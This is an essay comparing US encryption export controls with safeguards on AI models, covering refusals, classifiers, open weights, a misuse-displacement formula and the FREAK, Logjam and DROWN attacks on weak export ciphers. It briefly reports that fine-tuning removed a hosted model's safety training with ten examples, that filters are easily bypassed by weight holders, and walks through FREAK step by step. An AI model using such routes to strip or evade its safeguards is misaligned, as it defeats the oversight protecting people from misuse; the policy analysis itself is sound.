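# What the restriction of cryptography teaches about safeguards in general-purpose AI models

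## Encryption, AI models and the points at which each can be controlled

A restriction built into a general-purpose technology can reduce misuse or merely move it to another tool. Governments faced the question of when each happens with encryption, the scrambling of messages so that outsiders cannot read them. They now face it again with general-purpose AI models, which answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on request. From the 1970s to 2000, the United States tried to keep strong encryption from criminals and foreign powers. It licensed exports, limited the strength of the encryption companies could sell abroad and promoted the Clipper chip, a device for which the government would hold spare keys. AI developers today train their models to decline dangerous requests, screen what users type and often keep the models on their own servers. Since June 2026, export licences have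 been added to these measures.

Researchers disagree about how well the encryption controls worked. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, calls them a failure and repeats the usual lesson that such controls struggle against software that people can copy almost for free. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, concludes that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users got it anyway. Both assessments can be right, because a control may stop many people without stopping the few it was meant for.

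### Ciphers and keys

A cipher is a method for scrambling a message, and a key is the secret value that determines how it is scrambled. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes encryption as combining readable text (plaintext) with a key to produce unintelligible text (ciphertext) that only someone with the right key should be able to decode. A very old cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With the key 3, BANK becomes EDQN. An eavesdropper who knows the method needs at most 25 tries to find the key.

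Modern ciphers are safe because there are too many keys to try. Engineers measure key length in bits, and each added bit doubles the work of trying every key. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. A government that wants to read other people's messages therefore cares about key length.

For most of history, two parties had to share a secret key before they could exchange encrypted messages. This worked for embassies and armies, but not for a shopper and a shop that have never met. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a solution, public-key cryptography. Each person makes two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it.

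A toy version of RSA, a public-key system from 1977, shows how this is possible. Let the public key be the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key the number 7. To send the message "4", the sender raises 4 to the third power, which gives 64, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31. The holder of the private key raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 4. An eavesdropper could work out the private key by splitting 33 into its factors, 3 and 11. If the number is hundreds of digits long, no published method lets today's computers find the factors in a useful time.

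Encryption works the same way whatever the message says, so a product that protects a bank protects a criminal equally well, and nobody has found a cipher that is strong for one and weak for the other. Kehl and colleagues list what came to depend on strong encryption once it was widely available: online banking, electronic medical records, tax filing and private networks for companies. But the police and intelligence agencies had a legitimate complaint, since the same products could hide conversations they had a warrant to hear.

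### Weights, hosted models and safeguards

An AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the units of an artificial neural network. During training, an algorithm adjusts them each time the model makes a mistake. The main stage of training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who obtains the finished weights can run and alter the model without repeating this process or paying for it.

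It matters a great deal who has the file containing a model's weights. A hosted model runs on its developer's or a cloud company's servers, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet without getting the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. There are steps in between, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use to models whose weights, data and code are freely available.

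Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples to change its behaviour. A clinic might fine-tune a model to write better medical notes, and someone else might do it to remove the safety training. A refusal is a model's trained tendency to decline certain requests. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller, AI system that checks requests or answers and can block them.

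The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) presents such measures as layers, with training first, classifiers next and monitoring after release, so that one layer may catch what another misses. Trained refusals are part of the weights and are copied with them, although fine-tuning can undo them, while the classifier remains on the server. For open-weight models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats add-on filters as trivial for anyone with the weights to disable or bypass.

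Like encryption, AI can be used for both good and harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) calls it dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is" and gives the example of systems that search software for weaknesses, which help both the person repairing a program and the person breaking into it. Unlike a cipher, a model usually receives requests in readable language, so its developer can try to allow some and block others. But a question about the weak points of a country's defences against epidemics reads the same whether a health official or an attacker typed it.

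### Where a restriction can act

Every restriction has a control point, the place where it acts. Brundage and colleagues used the term "points of control" in 2018 for, among others, the makers and sellers of robots, software suppliers and large online platforms. For encryption and AI models, distinguishing four control points is enough.

| Control point | Encryption | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Published design | Papers and books that describe ciphers. Every reader holds them. | Papers and code on how to build and train models. Every reader holds them. |
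| Product | Programs, telephones and chips that contain a cipher. The buyer holds them. | A file of weights. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model holds a copy. |
| Network or hosted service | Telephone and internet services that carry messages. The operator holds the traffic, often without the keys. | A hosted model with its classifiers, accounts and logs. The developer or cloud company holds all of it. |
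| Hardware | Ordinary computers and phones. Their owners hold them. | Specialised chips, mostly in data centres. The data-centre owners hold them. |

Control over the published design is the weakest. In the 1970s the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, tried to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding research on cryptography. Vermeer recounts that this failed, but that the agency did better from 1979, when it talked openly with universities and they agreed to a limited security review. AI research is at least as open. Brundage and colleagues observed that other people reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks. They suggested a risk assessment before publication in sensitive areas, but doubted that limits on code alone would fully succeed, because compliance is never perfect and a well-funded adversary can use espionage.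 However, a published design is less useful by itself in AI than in cryptography, because a competent programmer can turn a published cipher into a working product, while training a model also requires chips and money.

A product is easier to restrict before it is distributed. A government can tell a company which cipher it may ship abroad, but it can do little about copies that are already there. Likewise, nobody can recall a model's weights after release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which significantly hinders casual malicious users. A motivated user can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere.

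Encryption and AI models differ in how much the company running the service can read. A telephone company can give the police whatever crosses its lines, but if the callers hold the encryption keys, the police receive only ciphertext. The operator of a hosted model normally has the request in readable form, because the model must process it to answer. The operator can therefore filter requests, keep records, close accounts and repair a fault for every user at once. Brundage and colleagues recognised this possibility early and proposed studying "central access", in which customers use a capability without getting its technical details.

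This control point can also be bypassed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting open-weight models, cites an experiment in which researchers broke the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older hosted model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. They needed as few as ten examples, at a cost of under 20 cents. Hosted models still differ from open-weight ones because a company can inspect or close its fine-tuning service, while nobody can recall weights that have been downloaded. But the operator has to monitor the training examples that customers send as well as their questions.

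AI looks most controllable at the level of hardware, where encryption looks least controllable. Vermeer compares encryption with nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering, and finds that only encryption lacks physical assets that a government can usefully control. Any computer can run a cipher, whereas large AI models need many specialised chips, whose export the United States already restricts. Monitoring built into the chips could in principle reveal what computations are running and for whom, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it cannot detect every kind of threat. *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists caps on computing power for unverified workloads among its remedies for large-scale misuse. These measures are still mostly at the planning stage. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from November 2026, calls hardware methods promising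 but notes that nobody has demonstrated them on frontier models. Vermeer also cautions that effective control of the hardware may be impossible if people can one day build dangerous models on general-purpose machines.

### Counting displacement

Displacement occurs when misuse that a control blocks in one place continues through another route, tool or supplier. The other tool is called a substitute, such as a foreign encryption product or an open-weight model. A simple formula shows how much a control's effect depends on displacement. The formula is only an aid to thought, and the numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

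Suppose that a share b of misusers defeat the control, for instance with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model or its filters to allow what they are meant to block. The remaining share, 1 − b, is stuck. Of these, a share s switch to a substitute and the rest give up. The substitute serves the switchers r times as well as the original did, where r runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (just as good). Taking the misuse before the control as 1, what is left afterwards is:

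misuse left = b + (1 − b) · s · r

Suppose there are 1,000 misusers, b = 0.05 and s = 0.8. Fifty get past the control. Of the other 950 misusers, 760 switch to a substitute and 190 give up. If the substitute is nearly as good, with r = 0.9, the switchers do as much harm as 684 misusers did before. Together with the 50 who get past the control, this leaves about 73% of the misuse. If the substitute is poor, with r = 0.2, the switchers do only as much harm as 152 did before, and about 20% of the misuse remains.

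The control is equally strong in both cases, but its strength hardly matters in the first. Even a perfect control, with b = 0, would leave 72% of the misuse when r is 0.9, so a developer who spent heavily on closing the last loopholes would reduce misuse by little more than one percentage point. The share of misuse prevented is (1 − b) · (1 − s·r), so a strong control can prevent much of the misuse only if the alternatives are poor.

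*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones. The value of r for AI depends on the task. For help that the best hosted models could already give two years ago, an open-weight model may now be as good, so r may be close to 1. For something that only the newest hosted model can do, r may be near 0, but it will rise as open models catch up. Restricting a new capability may therefore provide months of protection, which is worthwhile if defenders use the time.

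The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a related idea, marginal risk, as the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The report warns that small additions can accumulate. In the formula, with b and s as above, each release that raises r by 0.1 adds 7.6 percentage points to the misuse left, so seven such releases raise it from 20% to 73%.

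The formula's worst simplification is that it treats all misusers alike. Skilled and determined people are more likely to defeat a control, and they may do far more damage than the rest. If the 5% who get through are responsible for half the harm, then b is 0.5 when measured as a share of harm instead of a share of people. Even with a poor substitute (r = 0.2), 58% of the harm remains. Vermeer's conclusion that controls on encryption limited its spread but did not stop motivated people describes roughly this kind of control.

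The formula does not measure the harm to lawful users, which has to be counted separately. Suppose a classifier receives a million lawful requests for every thousand harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful ones, producing 10,000 false positives. If each harmful request represents one misuser in the example above, the classifier prevents 266 misuses when the substitute is good and 798 when it is poor, while lawful users lose 10,000 answers in both cases.

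## The export licence for encryption: how it worked and whom it stopped

Until the 1970s governments were almost the only buyers of encryption, and American law classed it with weapons. A company that wanted to sell an encryption product abroad needed a licence from the State Department. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study for Congress by sixteen experts, gives two purposes for this. Officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad. They also wanted to know what companies were developing and to influence it, which was easy when every exporter needed their permission. Senior intelligence officials accepted that in the long run they would be able to read less and less foreign traffic.

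### From the munitions list to the Commerce Department

The United States kept two lists of controlled goods. The State Department ran the Munitions List, for military items, and the Commerce Department ran a list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Until 1983 every export of encryption needed its own State Department licence. The exporter named the product and the customer, and the National Security Agency (NSA) assessed how the sale would affect national security.

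Which list a product was on mattered a great deal to the company selling it. The State Department could take as long as it liked, refuse for very general reasons and ignore foreign companies selling the same thing, and no court could review its decision. The Commerce Department had 120 days, needed specific grounds for a refusal and had to consider foreign competition. After one Commerce review, a company could usually sell the product without asking again. Most of the changes after 1983 moved some kind of product from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. By 1990 products that only verify identities or detect tampering had moved, because they hide nothing from an eavesdropper.

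In 1992 the NSA and the software industry agreed on a fast track for mass-market programs. A program qualified if it used RC2 or RC4, two ciphers from the company RSA Data Security, with a 40-bit key. To close obvious loopholes, the program could not let users change the cipher or lengthen the key, and it could not encrypt the same data with both ciphers in turn. The State Department sent the program's maker some test data and a key, and the maker encrypted the data with the program and returned the result. If the result was correct, the program moved automatically to the Commerce Department's list. The National Research Council could find no analysis behind the figure of 40 bits and suspected a political compromise.

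Stronger products still needed a State Department licence, and companies complained about the wait. One company wanted to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its contacts in government promised a "rubber-stamp" approval, but it was still waiting more than a year later. The NSA replied, correctly, that decisions took only a few weeks, but it counted from the formal application, which companies generally filed after long negotiations about what they would have to change. Even a business traveller with encryption on a laptop needed a temporary export licence, and although everyone agreed that this was silly, the government took two years to write the exemption.

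In November 1996 President Clinton moved export licensing of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department. Diffie and Landau (2000) recall in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the licensing staff moved with it, so many people expected little to change. Diffie, who had helped invent public-key cryptography, was a prominent critic of the controls.

At the same time, the government let companies export products with 56-bit keys during 1997 and 1998, including those that used its own Data Encryption Standard (DES), if they promised to develop key recovery. This was similar to key escrow, but a private company would hold the spare keys. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* reports that the licences lasted six months and that a company could lose its licence if it made no progress towards key recovery. Eleven companies formed an alliance to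 work on the idea, and it grew to more than fifty. It is doubtful how many of them were committed to key recovery. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA, belonged to the alliance but wrote in the *New York Times* that key recovery was like giving the government "the keys to all of our personal and professional lives". In September 1998 the government dropped the condition and allowed 56-bit exports without it, but by then customers wanted 128-bit keys.

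### What 40, 56 and 128 bits meant

An attacker must try half the possible keys, on average, to break a cipher that has no flaws. Diffie and Landau estimate that an ordinary personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month.

Programmers soon did much better. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, attacked a message from the "secure" order form on Netscape's website. He used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, and found the 40-bit key in eight days, after trying a little more than half of the possible keys. In January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also needed eight days, but used a single graphics computer that cost $83,000. A year later Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, won an RSA contest by finding a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations.

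A 56-bit key lasted a little longer. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, demonstrated a machine that had cost less than $250,000 and used about 1,800 purpose-built chips. It found a DES key in 56 hours, as Rhysider recounts in a podcast with the group's director, Cindy Cohn. The group later cut the time to 22 hours with help from the winners of an earlier contest.

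The table shows how long the MIT student's computer (830,000 keys a second) and the EFF machine (about 90 billion a second) would take to try every key, assuming that each is equally fast with every cipher.

| Key length | Possible keys | $83,000 computer, 1996 | EFF machine, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2,750 years | 9 days |
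| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.3 × 10^25 years | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

The EFF machine would need almost nine billion times the age of the universe to crack a 128-bit key, and using a hundred times as many machines would make no practical difference.

A cap on key length can keep messages readable for the NSA and secret from criminals only while the NSA has far more computing power than anyone else. By 1996 a 40-bit cap no longer did this, because a student could break a key of that length. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every eighteen months, a fixed key length becomes about six times cheaper to break in four years, and the cap on mass-market software stayed at 40 bits from 1992 until the end of 1996. The danger to an ordinary shopper was still small, because one stolen card number was not worth eight days' use of an $83,000 computer, but the details of a merger would be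 worth that to a competitor.

Even a 40-bit key made interception harder for the NSA. Diffie and Landau point out that an interception system must decide in a fraction of a second whether a message is worth recording, and it cannot do that if it must first search for a key. Encryption marks a message as interesting when few messages are encrypted, but when millions are, weak encryption is enough to fill the eavesdropper's disks with material that nobody can sort. The 1992 deal was therefore a real concession by the NSA, although it gave companies a poor product.

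### Whom the licence stopped

The licence mainly stopped companies that sold mass-market software. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales. In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA reported that they had found no general-purpose software with encryption from foreign manufacturers. An office abroad that wanted a good program for documents or e-mail usually bought an American one, with weak encryption or none.

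American law never limited the encryption that companies could sell at home, but the export rules affected Americans anyway. Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and Canada. Its downloadable version had 40-bit encryption because foreigners could download it too, and far more Americans used that version than the boxed one. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected that many would not.

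Writing a second version of a program costs fairly little, but marketing, supporting and maintaining it costs much more, and the two versions have to work together. Diffie and Landau add that selling a stronger version to Americans shows foreign customers that they are getting a weaker product. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it often sold the exportable version to everyone. Some companies left encryption out. One also removed the functions that checked users' identities, though it could have exported them freely.

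Nobody knows how many years the export controls delayed the spread of encryption. The FBI told the National Research Council that they "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products within the United States. But most people were not asking for encryption, and the Council could not separate the effect of the rules from the lack of interest. I think the rules may still have mattered, because people who don't care about encryption will use it only if it comes switched on, and the rules discouraged companies from supplying it that way.

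Some of the harm to lawful users is easier to see. In China, intruders copied papers and computer files from a support office of a multinational company. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the company had trouble getting permission to use encryption there because a Chinese firm owned the site. In another case, the State Department held up an export to an American bank's branch in China because of the country's human-rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract.

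The estimates of lost sales are unreliable. The National Research Council could only place the affected market between several hundred million and many tens of billions of dollars a year. Customers who avoid American suppliers rarely explain why, and nobody could say how much of a spreadsheet program's price was for the encryption. Kehl and colleagues cite a 1998 Economic Strategy Institute projection of $35 billion to $95 billion in losses over five years. The weak ciphers remained in web software long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still exploit them.

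### Whom the licence missed

The licence did little against the most capable targets, because the major powers mostly designed their own ciphers, which no control on American products could affect.

The export licence also failed to keep Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) inside the United States. PGP was a free program for encrypting e-mail that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote in 1991, and it used much longer keys than the export rules allowed. Zimmermann told people not to use it outside the country, but somebody else posted it to an international discussion group on the internet, and it spread around the world. In 1993 the government began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann. While the case was open, MIT's publishing house printed the program as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government did not try to stop it. The government dropped the case in January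 1996 without bringing charges or giving a reason.

PGP seems to have worried officials less than the investigation suggests. Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people involved in the disputes of the 1990s, and several remembered PGP as far too difficult for most users. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, said the agency would gladly have left encryption to companies earning less than $10 million a year, because it expected them to make mistakes it could exploit. These memories were more than twenty years old, and former officials have some reason to play down a program they failed to stop. But in 1996 the National Research Council described similar reasoning among officials, that two copies of a good encryption program abroad were no threat to national security, while 20 million might be.

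Critics of the controls preferred to count encryption products. In 1993 the Software Publishers Association, an industry group, found 143 foreign products and 133 American ones. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of US Export Regulations*, found that development was spreading to more countries. They counted over 500 foreign companies that made or distributed such products, in nearly 70 countries, and rated the products' average quality as comparable to that of American ones. In a survey published in 2016, long after the controls had ended, Bruce Schneier, Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States.

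These counts show that a determined buyer could find encryption, but not that ordinary buyers did. The National Research Council read the brochures and manuals for a sample of foreign products and found alarming weaknesses. One British product accepted a key of a single character, and the manual for another product suggested that a user named Bill might choose "billbum". The Council had no reason to think that separate American encryption programs were better on average. But most people did not want a separate program and used whatever came with their browser or office software. In the displacement formula, s and r were both high for people determined to hide something, but s was close to zero for everyone else.

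The controls also helped create foreign substitutes, which improved the longer the rules lasted. An American company could legally sell a foreign partner a modifiable program without encryption, and the partner could then add strong encryption and sell it from abroad. RSA announced that it would fund Chinese government scientists to work on new encryption software. By 1998 an official advisory committee had found many American software companies making such arrangements, and it named German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli firms among those that had benefited.

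### Exceptions for trusted users

Banks could buy strong encryption long before most other customers. Products used only for banking or money transfers could have keys of any length, and banks could usually get licences to use strong encryption for their other messages. The government considered the world's financial system worth protecting, and banks were already the main customers for encryption when it made the exception. American-controlled companies abroad could usually get licences too, but this practice was unwritten, and sellers often could not find out in advance whether a foreign customer counted as American-controlled.

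Customers needed strong encryption for online banking too, but those abroad had export browsers, which were limited to weak encryption. From 1997 the government let Netscape and Microsoft build 128-bit encryption into those browsers, provided that it worked only with approved websites. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a small file signed by a trusted company, and approved banks could obtain a special kind. When a customer connected, the browser started with weak encryption, recognised the special certificate and then restarted the connection with 128-bit encryption. With other websites it used weak encryption throughout. This protected bank customers abroad, but it also put the strong cipher in every export browser, where only a check in the software kept people from using it with any website.

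Lotus Notes, a program for sharing documents and e-mail within companies, got a different compromise in 1996. Its export edition used 64-bit keys, but whenever it encrypted a message, it also encrypted 24 of the key's bits with the NSA's public key and attached the result. The NSA could recover those bits with its private key and then search for the other 40. Anyone else had to search for all 64, which takes almost 17 million (2^24) times as long. At the speed of the $83,000 computer, the NSA would have needed at most 15 days, and anyone else up to about 700,000 years.

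Customers thus had far better protection against criminals and competitors, but no better protection than before against the American government, so a foreign ministry had good reason to buy something else. The scheme also depended on the NSA keeping one private key secret, because anyone who stole it could reduce the effective key length of every message to 40 bits.

Bank licences and special certificates depended on the government knowing who the customer was. The government could identify a bank, which has an address and a regulator, but a small online shop or a private person had no way to qualify. By the late 1990s, these were the people who most needed encryption and did not have it.

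### The case for delay

Defenders of the controls never promised to stop encryption permanently, so its eventual spread does not refute them. In 1996 they could point out that few businesses abroad used encryption and that much of the traffic the United States intercepted was still readable. The National Research Council agreed that the controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption worldwide. Even Diffie and Landau write that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

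The best argument for delay is that many targets are careless, so a control that misses every skilled opponent can still be valuable to an intelligence agency. The Council expected rich governments and large corporations to be the most likely to develop their own systems, while small companies and poorer governments would depend more on what they could buy. Targets that depend on bought software use the encryption that comes with it, and if there is none, they send their messages unencrypted. The NSA could therefore read the messages of many people who could have encrypted them with an afternoon's effort but never did.

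The National Research Council accepted that the delay was real but still recommended relaxing the controls. It thought encryption would inevitably spread because it saw no way to contain the knowledge behind it. Controls had worked reasonably well for hardware, but software was much easier to copy and send abroad. Weak encryption also exposed American companies to spies and thieves, which harmed the national security and law enforcement that the policy was supposed to serve. And if foreign companies took over the market, the United States would lose its influence over the products and the detailed knowledge of them that it gained from licence applications.

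The Council wanted companies to be able to export 56-bit DES easily, but it did not want to abolish the controls. It also wanted the government to raise the limit from time to time as technology improved, the trade publication Tech Monitor reported. Officials could not easily reply that the experts would think differently if they knew the classified information, because thirteen of the sixteen members had security clearances and concluded that the classified details did not change the broad argument.

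By 1996 the Council had the better case. The benefit of the controls was shrinking as foreign products improved, and the harm was growing with every business that went online. The policy had been easier to defend in 1980, when few people outside banks and governments had anything to encrypt. But neither side ever showed publicly how many years of delay the controls had achieved or what the NSA had learned in that time. Without that information, nobody can say whether the policy did more good than harm over the whole period.

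### Why the government gave way

On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would remove almost all the restrictions, and the new rules appeared on 14 January 2000. Companies could now export retail products with keys of any length to almost any customer, including foreign governments, after a single review that was supposed to take no more than thirty days. Retail products were, roughly, those that sold widely and needed no tailoring to the individual customer. Equipment for protecting large communications networks did not count as retail, because those networks were the main targets of American interception. Anyone could publish the source code of a free encryption program on the internet if they notified the Commerce Department. Restrictions remained on sales of non-retail products to foreign governments and on all sales to countries under sanctions.

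Pressure from industry was probably the main reason for the retreat. Most of the people Jarvis and Martin interviewed thought that companies' fear of losing foreign markets had done more to end the key-escrow policy than PGP, the courts or Congress. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed and gave more weight to court rulings and public anger about privacy. Companies also cited the loss of foreign markets when they argued against the export licence. William Reinsch, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department, explained how the government's own interests had changed. If foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, he thought it better that they bought an American product than a foreign one "that we didn't know anything about".

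Congress was also about to act. By the time of the announcement, a bill to lift most of the restrictions had passed five committees and was sponsored by 258 members of the House of Representatives, a majority. By changing the rules itself, the administration avoided a law and kept the power to change them again. Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president, needed the support of Silicon Valley.

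Diffie and Landau add some less obvious reasons. An export licence presupposes a manufacturer who applies for it, but loose groups of programmers in many countries were now writing free software together. If an operating system left the United States without encryption, foreigners could add it. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, and manufacturers would not build strong encryption into it unless they could export it. The government also risked losing a lawsuit over the right to publish encryption code.

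Other countries had stopped cooperating too. In 1998 the United States persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, to exempt mass-market encryption only if its keys were no longer than 64 bits, but each country could decide how to apply the agreement. Then reports about ECHELON, an American-led interception network, convinced many Europeans that the United States was spying on their companies. In June 2000 the European Union ended controls on encryption exports among its members and close partners. The United States followed on 17 July so that its companies could compete on equal terms.

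After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor any other member of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea within weeks.

Lighter export rules remain. *Encryption Export Controls* (Grimmett, 2001), a briefing for Congress, reports that the Commerce Department required licences for some products and exempted others. According to the Export Law Blog, published encryption code needed no licence or review as long as the exporter sent the department a copy or a link. Since 2021, that notice has been required only for code that uses non-standard ciphers.

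## How weak export ciphers endangered websites fifteen years later

After January 2000 American companies no longer had to give foreign customers weak encryption, but web software kept supporting it. In 2015 and 2016 researchers published three attacks that exploited this support: FREAK, Logjam and DROWN. The attacks let an attacker read private connections between modern browsers and ordinary websites. Many of the people at risk were Americans, although the weak encryption had been meant for foreigners.

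### How a browser and a website agree on a cipher

A browser and a web server must agree on a cipher before they can exchange anything secret. They do this with TLS, the protocol behind addresses that begin with "https". Netscape designed the first versions in the 1990s under the name SSL.

In the opening exchange, called the handshake, the browser sends a list of the cipher suites (combinations of ciphers) it supports. The server picks one and sends back its choice with its certificate, which contains its public key. If they are using RSA, the browser generates a random secret, encrypts it with the public key and sends it to the server. Both sides compute the session keys from that secret. Finally, each sends the other a checksum of all the messages it has sent and received, calculated with the new keys. If somebody has altered a message on the way, the checksums do not match and the connection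 ends.

American servers had to accept both customers with strong browsers and foreigners with export browsers, so the designers of SSL put strong and weak suites on the same list. The weak ones limited session keys to 40 bits and public keys to 512. That is short for an RSA key, because an attacker can factor a number, which is far quicker than trying every key. Cavallar and her colleagues factored a 512-bit number, 155 digits long, on 22 August 1999. They pointed out that keys of this size often protected online shopping outside the United States. The White House announced the end of most export restrictions less than a month later.

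In 2000 a website that switched off the weak suites would have turned away customers who still had export browsers. Later, hardly anyone needed the weak suites, but leaving them on seemed to do no harm. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) notes that version 1.1 of the TLS standard explicitly deprecated the weak suites, and that mainstream software supported them anyway to remain compatible with older programs.

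Experts had reasons not to worry about export ciphers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, who coordinated the disclosure of FREAK, lists three in *Attack of the week* (2015): modern browsers no longer asked for export suites, experts thought hardly any servers accepted them, and factoring a 512-bit key for every connection seemed too much trouble. The handshake should also have protected users, because it chooses the strongest suite that both sides support. A browser that refused weak suites should have been safe with any server.

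### FREAK

To carry out FREAK, an attacker has to be able to intercept and change the traffic between a browser and a server, as the operator of a café's wireless network can. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The browser asks for ordinary RSA. The attacker changes the request to export RSA and passes it on.
2. The server still supports export RSA and agrees to use it. The attacker changes the reply so that the browser believes the server has chosen ordinary RSA.
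3. The server sends its certificate, which contains a strong 2,048-bit key, followed by an extra message with a temporary 512-bit key. The server has signed this message, so the signature is genuine.
4. An ordinary RSA handshake contains no such message, and the browser should break off. Because of a bug, it accepts the message and replaces the strong key with the weak one.
5. The browser encrypts its random secret with the weak key and sends it.
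6. The attacker factors the 512-bit number, works out the private key and decrypts the secret. The attacker can now compute the session keys.
7. The attacker uses those keys to forge the server's final checksum. The browser finds nothing wrong and begins to send data, which the attacker can read and alter.

Factoring an export key takes hours, longer than a browser will wait for a connection. But generating a new RSA key is fairly slow, so common server software made one export key when it started and used it until the next restart, often days later. An attacker could fetch the key, factor it and then attack every vulnerable browser that connected before the restart. Nadia Heninger of the University of Pennsylvania factored several such keys on computers rented from Amazon. According to *Attack of the week*, each took about seven and a half hours and cost $104.

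Beurdouche and colleagues found the browser bug by sending TLS programs messages in orders that the standard forbids. The standard describes the handshake for each kind of cipher separately and leaves programmers to combine them. Programmers reuse code across handshakes to save work, so a program that must accept an extra message in one handshake may wrongly accept it in another. The bug affected Safari, Internet Explorer, the standard Android browser and some versions of Chrome, but not Firefox.

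Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), who tracked the problem from the University of Michigan, reported scans showing that 26.3% of HTTPS servers still accepted export RSA on 3 March 2015. The share was 36.7% among servers with certificates that browsers trust and 9.6% among the million most popular domains. The vulnerable sites included those of the White House and the US tax authority, as well as the FBI's page for tips. To demonstrate the flaw, its discoverers altered what a visitor saw on the NSA's website.

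### Logjam and DROWN

Logjam attacks the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, another way for two sides to agree on a secret. Suppose both know the numbers 23 and 5. The browser picks a secret number, 3, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 10. The server does the same with its own secret number, 7, and sends 17. The browser then raises 17 to the power of 3, the server raises 10 to the power of 7, and both divide by 23 to get the remainder 14, their shared secret. An eavesdropper has seen only 10 and 17, and would have to work out one of the secret numbers to get 14. This is easy with 23 but very hard with a prime number hundreds of digits long. The export suites limited the prime to 512 bits.

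*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019, updated from a 2015 version) describes the Logjam attack. Like FREAK, it began with an attacker changing the browser's request to ask for an export suite. The server replied with a signed message containing a 512-bit prime. In TLS at the time, this message had the same form as an ordinary one and the signature did not cover the server's choice of suite, so the browser could not tell that the message belonged to an export handshake. Because this flaw was in the protocol, Logjam did not depend on a programming error in the browser.

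Most of the work of breaking Diffie-Hellman depends only on the prime, and servers shared their primes. Among popular sites that accepted the export version, 82% used the same prime, which was built into the Apache web server. After a week of calculations for each of the two most common primes, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Some browsers time out sooner, but an attacker could keep a Firefox connection open by sending warnings that reset its timer. The attack worked against 8.4% of the million most popular HTTPS sites and 3.4% of all servers with trusted certificates.

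The DROWN attack used SSL version 2, which is even older. It was obsolete by 1996 but was not officially deprecated until 2011, as CIO's *New TLS decryption attack affects one in three servers* reports. Administrators saw little danger in leaving it on, because modern browsers never used it. But *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) showed that if a server used the same RSA key for SSL version 2 and modern TLS, an attacker could record a modern connection and use the old protocol to decrypt it.

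The method builds on an attack that Daniel Bleichenbacher published in 1998. A secret encrypted with RSA has to follow a fixed format. If a server reveals whether a decrypted message has the right format, an attacker can send it many altered copies of a recorded message and gradually work out the secret. Developers therefore changed servers to hide the error by continuing with a random key when the format is wrong.

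In SSL version 2 this precaution does not work. The server immediately sends back something encrypted with the session key, and with an export cipher only 40 bits of that key are secret, so the attacker can find them by trying every possibility. The attacker then sends the same message again. The server uses the same key as before if the message's format is right, and a new random key if it is not.

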